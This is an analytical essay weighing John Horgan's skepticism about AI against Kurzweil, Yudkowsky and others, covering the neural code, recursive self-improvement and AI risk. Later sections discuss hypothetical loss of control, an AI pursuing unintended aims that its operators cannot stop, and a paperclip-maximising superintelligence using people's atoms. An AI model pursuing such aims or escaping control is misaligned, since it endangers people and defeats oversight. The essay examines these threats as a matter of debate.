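Who is right depends on what one wants to build. The genome limits how much of a newborn brain's design evolution can have stored in DNA, but not what an adult's brain contains after decades of experience. Kurzweil's number is therefore mildly encouraging for someone building a new mind that will learn for itself, but useless for someone trying to upload an existing person's mind. Even in the first case, the design may be very hard to find, because knowing that it is short doesn't reveal what it is.

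Aaron Saenz of the website Singularity Hub also sided with Kurzweil in 2010. He accused Horgan of treating the brain's complexity as a final obstacle and overlooking exponential growth. The first charge is largely fair, because Horgan lists what neuroscientists don't yet know and infers that they won't know it for many decades, without estimating how fast they are learning. The second is less fair. Horgan had discussed the growth of computing power and accepted the forecast for supercomputers, but he denied that understanding of the brain would keep pace.

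Myers made a similar complaint about Kurzweil, that "exponential" is not a magic word. A penny in the bank also grows exponentially, but at 5 percent interest it would be worth less than three cents after 20 years. To reach a million dollars in that time, it would have to double about every nine months. A forecast depends on the growth rate, and nobody has a good measure of how much neuroscientists know about the neural code or how quickly that knowledge is growing. Saenz had no more basis for predicting that the code would be deciphered soon than Horgan had for predicting that it would take a long time.

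### Aircraft without feathers

Yudkowsky uses a comparison with aircraft and birds to reject the idea that AI has to wait for neuroscience. He made a similar comparison about merging humans with machines, telling Horgan in 2016 that a century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and that a car would still be faster.

The example of aircraft shows that engineers can sometimes match nature without copying it, but not that they can do so with intelligence. The Wright brothers needed a general idea of lift and control, and built a wind tunnel to test theirs, but they didn't need to know how feathers grow. Horgan could reasonably have answered in 2016 that nobody had an equally good idea of how intelligence works.

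Koch and Tononi took a middle position. They doubted that detailed models of the brain would lead to a conscious machine within a few decades, and thought it more plausible to start with a simplified design based on the mammalian brain and let it evolve. Their goal was a conscious machine, and they had a theory of what consciousness requires. A light sensor has two states, so it generates one bit of information when a screen goes dark. A person who sees the dark screen rules out a huge number of other sights, which generates far more information. But a large number of states isn't enough. A camera with a million such sensors has 2 to the power of one million possible states, and nobody thinks it is conscious. Its sensors work independently, while a person sees the picture as a whole. Koch and Tononi say the camera lacks integrated information, which they measure by a quantity written Φ.

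They also proposed a practical test. A conscious machine shown a frame from the film *Repo Man* should recognize a liquor-store robbery and realize that one man has his hands up because the other is pointing a gun at him. It would have to do as well as a person on any picture. In 2008 no program came close. AI models can now describe scenes like this one, and nobody evolved them from a simplified mammal brain. This ability doesn't settle whether they are conscious. According to Koch and Tononi's theory, consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, so a machine could pass the test and still have a low Φ.

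### What scale did

Engineers have since built capable AI without the neural code, which neuroscientists have still not agreed on. Language models, which are large neural networks that learn by predicting text, can converse on almost any subject and write software. One of them, Claude, helped Levent Alpöge find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified in November 2026. Horgan can argue that these systems fall short of human intelligence in some respects, but lacking the code clearly didn't limit them as his argument implied.

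The designers of artificial neural networks did borrow from the brain. In his August 2026 column, Horgan retells an example from *Why Machines Learn*, a book by the science journalist Anil Ananthaswamy. More than half a century ago, neuroscientists experimenting on animals found cells that respond only to edges at a particular angle. Other cells combine those signals and respond to an edge at any angle, and further layers could in principle recognize shapes or faces. Findings like this inspired the layered networks that recognize images, giving designers a principle to work from, as lift did for the Wright brothers. The designers didn't first have to settle whether real neurons use a rate code or a temporal code.

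The success of language models also counts against Kurzweil's proposed route to AI, since nobody reverse-engineered a brain to build them. His timing has held up better. In *On being wrong about AI*, a blog post from December 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson names Kurzweil as one of the few who predicted what happened, though he adds that Kurzweil's other forecasts were so absurdly precise that it seemed no sound method could have produced them. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, commented that he felt the same conflict and was leaning toward Kurzweil. The growth in computing power that Kurzweil and Saenz emphasized did matter, because training large networks takes an enormous amount of computation. Kurzweil's idea of a simple design also holds up fairly well, since the program that defines a language model's network is short and nearly everything else in the model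 is numbers that training fills in.

Aaronson was explaining why he had been wrong to tell Yudkowsky in 2009 that superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. He says in his defense that hardly anyone foresaw what neural networks would do once they were big enough. Yudkowsky didn't either, and seems to have thought that someone would first have to discover a revolutionary key to AI. Researchers made progress mostly by making networks larger, and they still can't predict which abilities will emerge at which size. Misha Belkin, a machine learning theorist, commented that the theory accepted in 2010 had suggested such progress was impossible in the foreseeable future. He thought researchers had overestimated both that theory and the complexity of the human brain.

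Engineers thus built these systems without understanding brains or fully understanding the systems themselves. In 2008 Horgan wondered whether there was truth in an old joke that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too dim to try. Such a limit would be a problem for AI only if people had to understand a mind before they could make one.

Aaronson concluded that he had misused his own ignorance. He had thought he was being very uncertain, but he had demanded proof only from people who expected a dramatic change. Horgan made a similar mistake when he argued from the unsolved neural code that machines would never equal us. Not knowing how to build something is a reason to give a wide range of dates, rather than to predict that it will never happen. Horgan admitted in February 2026 that he hadn't foreseen ChatGPT, but that doesn't address this error, since nearly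 everyone failed to foresee it.

### Understanding and caring

When Horgan writes about chatbots, he relies less on the neural code than on what he thinks machines lack. In *Cutting Through the ChatGPT Hype* (2023), he reports a talk by Erik Larson, whose book on the limits of AI came out in 2021. Larson conceded that ChatGPT had overcome problems that the book said wouldn't be solved soon. He still thought it probably wouldn't lead to general intelligence, because it lacked common sense. A person who sees a wet street infers that it has rained, but knows that a burst hydrant is possible and can judge which is more likely. Larson had assumed that programmers would have to laboriously build such knowledge into a machine. He said that ChatGPT only predicted words from past text, and that it invented causal links between unrelated events.

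Larson's phrase "dead end" now looks wrong, since the same general approach led to systems that do original mathematics. His other complaint, that nobody can tell in advance which questions will make ChatGPT fail, has held up better. His old assumption about common sense resembles Horgan's about the neural code, in that each man thought the route he knew was the only one.

Two days later, in *Can a Chatbot Be Aware That It's Not Aware?* (2023), Horgan published his conversations with a chatbot called Pi. His friend Robert Wright had urged him to try it after Horgan said that ChatGPT couldn't possibly be as smart as enthusiasts claimed. Horgan asked Pi why quantum mechanics comes in two mathematical forms, one with matrices and one with differential equations. Pi answered that matrices describe the general behavior of quantum systems, while the equations describe individual particles at specific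 times or places. After one more answer, Horgan told Pi that it explained these things better than the human experts he knew. Pi's first answer was misleading. Physicists have known since 1926 that the two forms are equivalent, and they use whichever is more convenient. Horgan didn't challenge the answer, though it was a good example of fluency without understanding.

He wrote in the same column that we can never be sure whether a machine is sentient. In July 2026 Horgan called the debate over AI consciousness irresolvable, because he can't even be sure that other people are conscious. Yet in August he wrote that a machine can represent the things he cares about and pretend to care about them, "but it can't actually care". These positions conflict. If caring involves feeling something, nobody can know that a machine doesn't care, because nobody can know whether it feels. Researchers can test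 for caring in a machine's behavior if it only means pursuing some things over others.

He ends the August column by asking whether an AI that doesn't question itself is truly intelligent. A few lines earlier, he compares his habit of revising his beliefs to backpropagation, which traces a network's error back through its connections so that each one can be adjusted to reduce the error. By that comparison, an AI does question itself, at least during training. Self-questioning is also a doubtful test of intelligence. Koch and Tononi mention people swerving through traffic on a motorcycle, who are vividly conscious without reflecting on themselves. Riding like that also takes a good deal of intelligence.

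Horgan's position is easier to defend if he claims only that machines think differently from people. According to Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Machine learning*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in August 2026 that AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as humans do. But AI may not need to think as humans do to work, just as an airplane doesn't need to fly as a bird does.

In 2008 Horgan was willing to settle for a neural code that works. He expected people to accept one for the same reason physicists accept quantum mechanics, which leaves much unexplained but lets them predict and manipulate the world. He asked who would care whether we comprehend our minds if we can control them. By that standard, an AI's results count in its favor even if nobody knows what it experiences. Horgan called it impressive when ChatGPT suggested three fixes for his son's broken-down dump truck and the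 first one worked. In *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life* (2026), he was also impressed by an email from an AI agent called Wren about the dispute over Russell Funk's disruptiveness study. The email laid out both sides' claims and disclosed that Wren had read only the parts outside the paywall.

By November his objections were mostly moral and economic. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?* (2026), he makes fun of the biologist Richard Dawkins for gushing that a chatbot understands him. He also says that Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, invited him to apply for work grading how well their models reason. One of his reasons against applying is that Mercor pays human experts to help build models that can replace them. In making this objection, he assumes that the models will be able to do the experts' work.

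## Does Horgan dismiss the risks of AI?

Horgan called the singularity a religious vision in 2008 and was soon calling its believers a cult. "Science Cult" came out in 2009. In June 2010 he wrote in Scientific American about the "Singularity" cult, adding that "cult" was his word, not that of The New York Times, which had just run what he considered a puff piece on Kurzweil. He evidently stands by the word, since he used it again in "The Singularity Cult" in October 2025 and recommended that column at the end of several others in 2026.

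Horgan has always said that belief in the Singularity is harmful as well as false. In a passage that The Dish quoted in 2008, he borrowed the phrase "the rapture for nerds" from the science fiction writer Ken MacLeod and listed problems that engineers should be helping to solve instead. The list included terrorism, nuclear proliferation, famine and AIDS, but not AI. By 2026 he feared that AI's overall effects would be catastrophic, though he still didn't worry that machines would destroy humanity.

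The comparison with religion has some scholarly support. Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the belief in transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Judaeo-Christian ideas about the end of the world. These origins may well explain why the belief caught on in Western countries, but they are not evidence about what machines will be able to do. John Messerly made a similar point in IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, which criticizes Horgan by name and argues that a belief can come from a yearning and still be true.

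### The wrong opponent

In 2008, Horgan mistook Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. By the time of their 2016 interview, he knew he had been wrong, and he called Yudkowsky "no one's follower". He still made the comparison with religion, likening Yudkowsky to the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

The mistake mattered because many of Horgan's objections to Kurzweil don't apply to Yudkowsky. Kurzweil dates the singularity by extrapolating the growth of computing power, but Yudkowsky told Horgan that AI is a software problem and that nobody can use Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when it will arrive. Horgan could have agreed with this, and also with Yudkowsky's views that the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010 and that it was false to tell people they were on course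 for wonderful times.

In 2016, Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he had a chance of becoming "a superintelligent cyborg". Yudkowsky replied that he didn't want to be a cyborg and that Horgan shouldn't add extra details. Two things together can never be more probable than either one alone, but people often judge them to be. In 1982, one group of forecasting experts gave a higher probability to a Russian invasion of Poland together with a break in diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union than another group gave to the break alone.

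The same rule shows why it's a mistake to attack the singularity as a package. Suppose superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving and, if it does, a 10 percent chance of bringing immortality. The package then has a 5 percent chance, so a critic can fairly call it far-fetched, but superintelligence alone still has a 50 percent chance.

Horgan also asked whether Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, believed in the singularity. She compared this to asking whether someone "believed in" robotic trucking. She said a person can expect driverless trucks without accepting a doctrine of "robotruckism".

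### What motives can show

Yudkowsky objected to psychoanalyzing believers. He argued that some people will be escapist whatever the facts of computer science are, so finding escapists among believers is not strong evidence against the belief. He compared the question to whether there are goblins in a closet, which should be settled by looking inside rather than by noting that belief in goblins is childish.

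He is right about that, but motives matter when someone relies on a forecaster's word instead of the reasons behind it. Suppose a reader gives superintelligence a 20 percent chance this century, and then an expert predicts it. If the expert would make that prediction 90 percent of the time when it is true and 30 percent when it is false, the reader should raise the estimate to about 43 percent. If the expert longs for superintelligence, and would predict it 80 percent of the time even when it is false, the reader should raise the estimate only to about 22 percent.

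Horgan therefore had good reason to discount predictions by people who hoped to live forever. But a worthless forecast gives a reader whose estimate is 20 percent no reason to lower it. Believers' wishful thinking can't support Horgan's claim that machines will never equal us.

"Escapist" doesn't describe Yudkowsky well either, since he expects disaster by default. An essay for the Social Science Research Council extends the religious comparison to such warnings. Its author sees in them the old pattern of chaos followed by paradise, and concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. That doesn't follow either, because people have told stories about plagues and floods since antiquity, and governments still need to prepare for both.

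### The size of the next step

Yudkowsky wanted Horgan to ask instead about *k*, the size of each self-improvement an AI makes divided by the size of the one before. If *k* is 0.5 and the first improvement is one unit, the total reaches 1.998 units after ten rounds and never passes 2.

If *k* is 1.1, the process starts slowly, with gains of 1, 1.1 and 1.21 units. But the fiftieth gain is 1.1⁴⁹, or about 107 times the first, and the total by then is more than 1,100 units. The speed also depends on how long a round takes. Fifty rounds take less than a year if each lasts a week, but half a century if each lasts a year.

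Yudkowsky offered several kinds of evidence that *k* could exceed 1. He argued that investment in chess computers didn't bring diminishing returns once they passed the best human players, as it should have if human intelligence were a ceiling. This is good evidence against a ceiling, but weak evidence about *k*, because people made most of those improvements. A closer case is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself. It became stronger than any human, but its gains shrank as training went on, as they would with *k* below 1. But AlphaZero couldn't redesign its own learning method, the kind of self-improvement Yudkowsky had in mind.

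He also argued that because mutations with very small benefits don't reliably spread through a population, the changes that made our ancestors more intelligent must have kept helping them survive. This suggests that useful changes don't run out just below the human level. But evolution didn't get any better at producing mutations as our ancestors grew more intelligent, so its history contains no example of self-improvement. The gains in intelligence could also have shrunk while their survival value rose, for instance because language made a little extra intelligence far more useful.

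Yudkowsky's last argument was about physics. Signals in human nerve fibers travel at about a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse gives off about a million times the minimum heat that physics requires. He asked why the brain's software should be any closer to perfect than its hardware. He added that humans have roughly the least intelligence needed to build a computer, because otherwise a less intelligent species would already have built one. These points make it very likely that greater intelligence than ours is possible, but they don't show how hard it is to achieve.

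AI models now write some of the code that their developers use to build new models, so the feedback Yudkowsky described could begin while people still do much of the research. But faster progress alone would not show that *k* is above 1. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of improvement per round, and each unit lets AI add *k* units in the next round, *k*² in the one after, and so on. If *k* is 0.5, progress levels off near 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, or two units per round. If *k* is 1.1, progress passes two units in the second round and keeps accelerating. A doubling of the pace is consistent with either value. To tell which is right, researchers would have to see whether the pace levels off, and separate AI's contribution from the effects of more computing power and staff.

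The apparent *k* also depends on the units. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The time horizon has doubled repeatedly, and each doubling adds twice as many hours as the last, which looks like a *k* of 2. If progress is counted in doublings instead, every step is the same size, which looks like a *k* of 1. Neither number is the *k* Yudkowsky meant, because people and extra computers contributed to every step.

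Yudkowsky was more confident than his evidence justified. He conceded that nobody knew how far away strong self-improvement was, and that estimates should therefore span a wide range of dates. Yet he called a world in which his institute's work proved unnecessary "just a fond dream". His arguments are strong against the view that intelligence stops at the human level, but much weaker as proof that an intelligence explosion will happen.

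### Mosquito nets

Horgan's complaint that the singularity distracts people from serious problems doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Yudkowsky answered it by describing two possible worlds. In one, AI's abilities never grow explosively, or ordinary engineering methods keep it under control, or advanced AIs turn out to be nice. His institute's work is wasted, and the money should have gone to mosquito nets to prevent malaria. In the other, people fight malaria and climate change successfully, but then an AI that nobody learned to control kills the children they saved. He thought the second world was more likely.

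The value of research on AI risk depends on how much it reduces the danger, as well as on how likely the danger is. With about 8 billion people alive, a research program that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10,000 saves 800,000 lives on average. If it lowers the chance by only one in 10 billion, it saves less than one life on average, and the money would have been better spent on mosquito nets. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and Yudkowsky didn't give Horgan an estimate. Horgan is therefore right that spending money on a remote danger has a real cost.

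However, worry about AI diverts effort from war and poverty only if the people involved would otherwise have worked on those problems, and Horgan gives no evidence that they would have. His complaint fits Kurzweil's admirers better than Yudkowsky, who was asking people to get to work. Someone who expects technology to fix everything by 2045 has less reason to fix anything now.

The complaint is also harder for Horgan to make now that he counts AI among the serious problems himself. He would have to argue that loss of control, in which an AI pursues unintended aims and its operators can't stop it, is too unlikely or too hard to prevent to deserve some of the effort.

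### Would a superintelligence be peaceful?

In one question to Yudkowsky, Horgan said he liked to think that superintelligent beings would be nonviolent because they would realize that violence is stupid, and he asked whether this was naive. Yudkowsky thought it was. He said that an action can be a stupid way of getting what one wants, but a basic want can't be stupid in that sense. A machine that wanted only to make as many paperclips as possible wouldn't be making a mistake, and it wouldn't need to hate people to use their atoms for something else.

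Horgan had seen for himself that intelligence doesn't make people peaceful. He recalls visiting the Nevada Test Site in December 1985, where highly intelligent scientists were studying bombs. The next day, they set off a nuclear device in a tunnel. Horgan hated nuclear weapons and wanted research on them to stop, but the technical details entranced him and he wished he could watch the test.

Horgan's hope is more plausible if he means that violence is usually a poor method. Parties of similar strength often do better by cooperating than by fighting. Yudkowsky replied that this reasoning fails once one side can destroy the other no matter what the weaker side does. That is true, but it applies only if an AI gets very far ahead of everyone else. If progress is gradual, and many AIs and governments can check one another, cooperation might remain the better strategy.

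Horgan could also appeal to moral internalism, the view that any mind that truly understands what is right will want to do it. Yudkowsky allowed that this was conceivable but rejected it with little more than a mention of David Hume. His answer to another question contains a better reply. He said there that superintelligences are an enormous range of possible minds, not a tribe with shared customs, and that all of humanity is a tiny dot in that range. Horgan's hope requires nearly all of these minds to be peaceful. Some would be harmless, but engineers would have to know how to pick one out.

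### The harms Horgan fears

Horgan worries most about what people will do with AI. In July 2026 he wrote that "AI pushers" had designed their products to be addictive, and that almost everyone he knew was using them for almost everything. He fears that people will stop doing the kind of hard thinking that made AI possible. He also accuses AI companies of paying human experts to help replace human experts, rewarding obedient politicians and crushing defiant ones, and selling systems that "monitor, control and kill people".

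He had given a longer list in May. *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* (2026) reports on a talk at Stevens by the linguist Emily Bender, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025) with the sociologist Alex Hanna. Stevens planned to offer an AI major and hoped that AI would help it through hard times in academia, which Horgan found ironic because he considers AI one of their causes. He calls AI companies war profiteers, citing new deals with the Pentagon, and asks whether news organizations that partner with them can still report on them critically. He also objects to the electricity that data centers use and to the hidden labor behind AI. In March a driverless Waymo taxi had greatly impressed him, but one of his students then told him that people supervise the cars remotely.

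Horgan admits to one of the faults on the list. Bender and Hanna object to people who make machines look better by belittling humans, and he did this in his 2023 column "Free Will and ChatGPT-Me". He now thinks such jokes help AI companies.

Horgan's evidence is uneven. The Pentagon deals and media partnerships are documented, but for addiction he offers little beyond the habits of people he knows. His worry about jobs is also in tension with Bender's view that language models understand no more than parrots do. If AI can do an expert's work, it is more than a con; otherwise, employers who replace experts with it will get worse work, which is bad for everyone but is a different problem. By July Horgan had moved away from Bender on this point, calling AI a "civilization-transforming technology".

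### The protection racket

Horgan made his best-known charge against the companies in a June 2023 column, "How AI Moguls Are Like Mobsters." At the end of May, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and more than 300 others had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Bove, 2023). Horgan later summarized the column as comparing AI executives to gangsters running a protection racket, who promise to protect people from a threat they create.

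Horgan endorses Bender and Hanna's related argument that talk of doom is a clever form of advertising, because it implies that AI products are extraordinarily powerful and casts their makers as heroes. Grba (2025), an artist and scholar in Belgrade, likewise writes that speculation about superintelligence fuels corporate rhetoric.

The suspicion is reasonable for executives who warn about the systems they are building. It doesn't explain Yudkowsky, who was warning about superintelligence years before OpenAI existed. In 2016 he told Horgan that he would ideally move the research to an island, where scientists could work without publishing results that brought the danger closer. And not every executive found doom useful for selling AI. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, largely dismissed the danger in an interview with Wired the same month that Horgan's column appeared.

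Horgan's comparison of AI companies to a protection racket also works against his conclusion. In the same paragraph, he asserts both that the companies are creating the threat they describe and that the threat is only hype. Gangsters can sell protection because they really will burn down the shop, so the comparison fits only if the threat from AI is real, in which case governments should take control of it away from the companies. If the threat is only hype, the companies are engaged in false advertising.

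### Extinction as science fiction

Horgan has mentioned extinction several times without arguing about it. In July 2026 he dismissed the fear of superintelligent robots as "sci-fi bullshit" and then discussed the harms he does fear. In May he relayed Bender and Hanna's description of doom scenarios as an old science fiction trope.

He came closest to the subject in February, in *What Is It Like to Be a Superintelligent Machine?* (2026). The column begins with Iain Banks's novel *Excession*, in which superintelligent spaceships explore imaginary mathematical worlds, then turns to the film *Her*, in which a chatbot outgrows the man who loves her and leaves him. Horgan also recalls a 1981 drug trip in which he became a cosmic computer at the end of time. He guesses that such a machine would go mad trying to explain why anything exists. He never considers what else a superintelligent machine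 might do to people.

Calling an idea science fiction doesn't show that it's wrong. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one, and Horgan himself compares AI to nuclear weapons. Losing control of AI doesn't require robots or conscious machines, so his view that nobody can settle whether AI is conscious is no reason to dismiss the risk.

Horgan's own account of the AI companies makes loss of control more worrying. Yudkowsky told him in 2016 that a good outcome would take hard work that "key actors may not have immediate incentives to do". In Horgan's view, the companies are such actors, since they seek wealth and power regardless of the harm to others and have allied themselves with a president who opposes regulation of AI. If he is right about them, they are unlikely to give up a profitable system just because it has become hard to control.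 To go on dismissing the danger, he needs a reason to think that no system they build could get out of control, and he hasn't given one.
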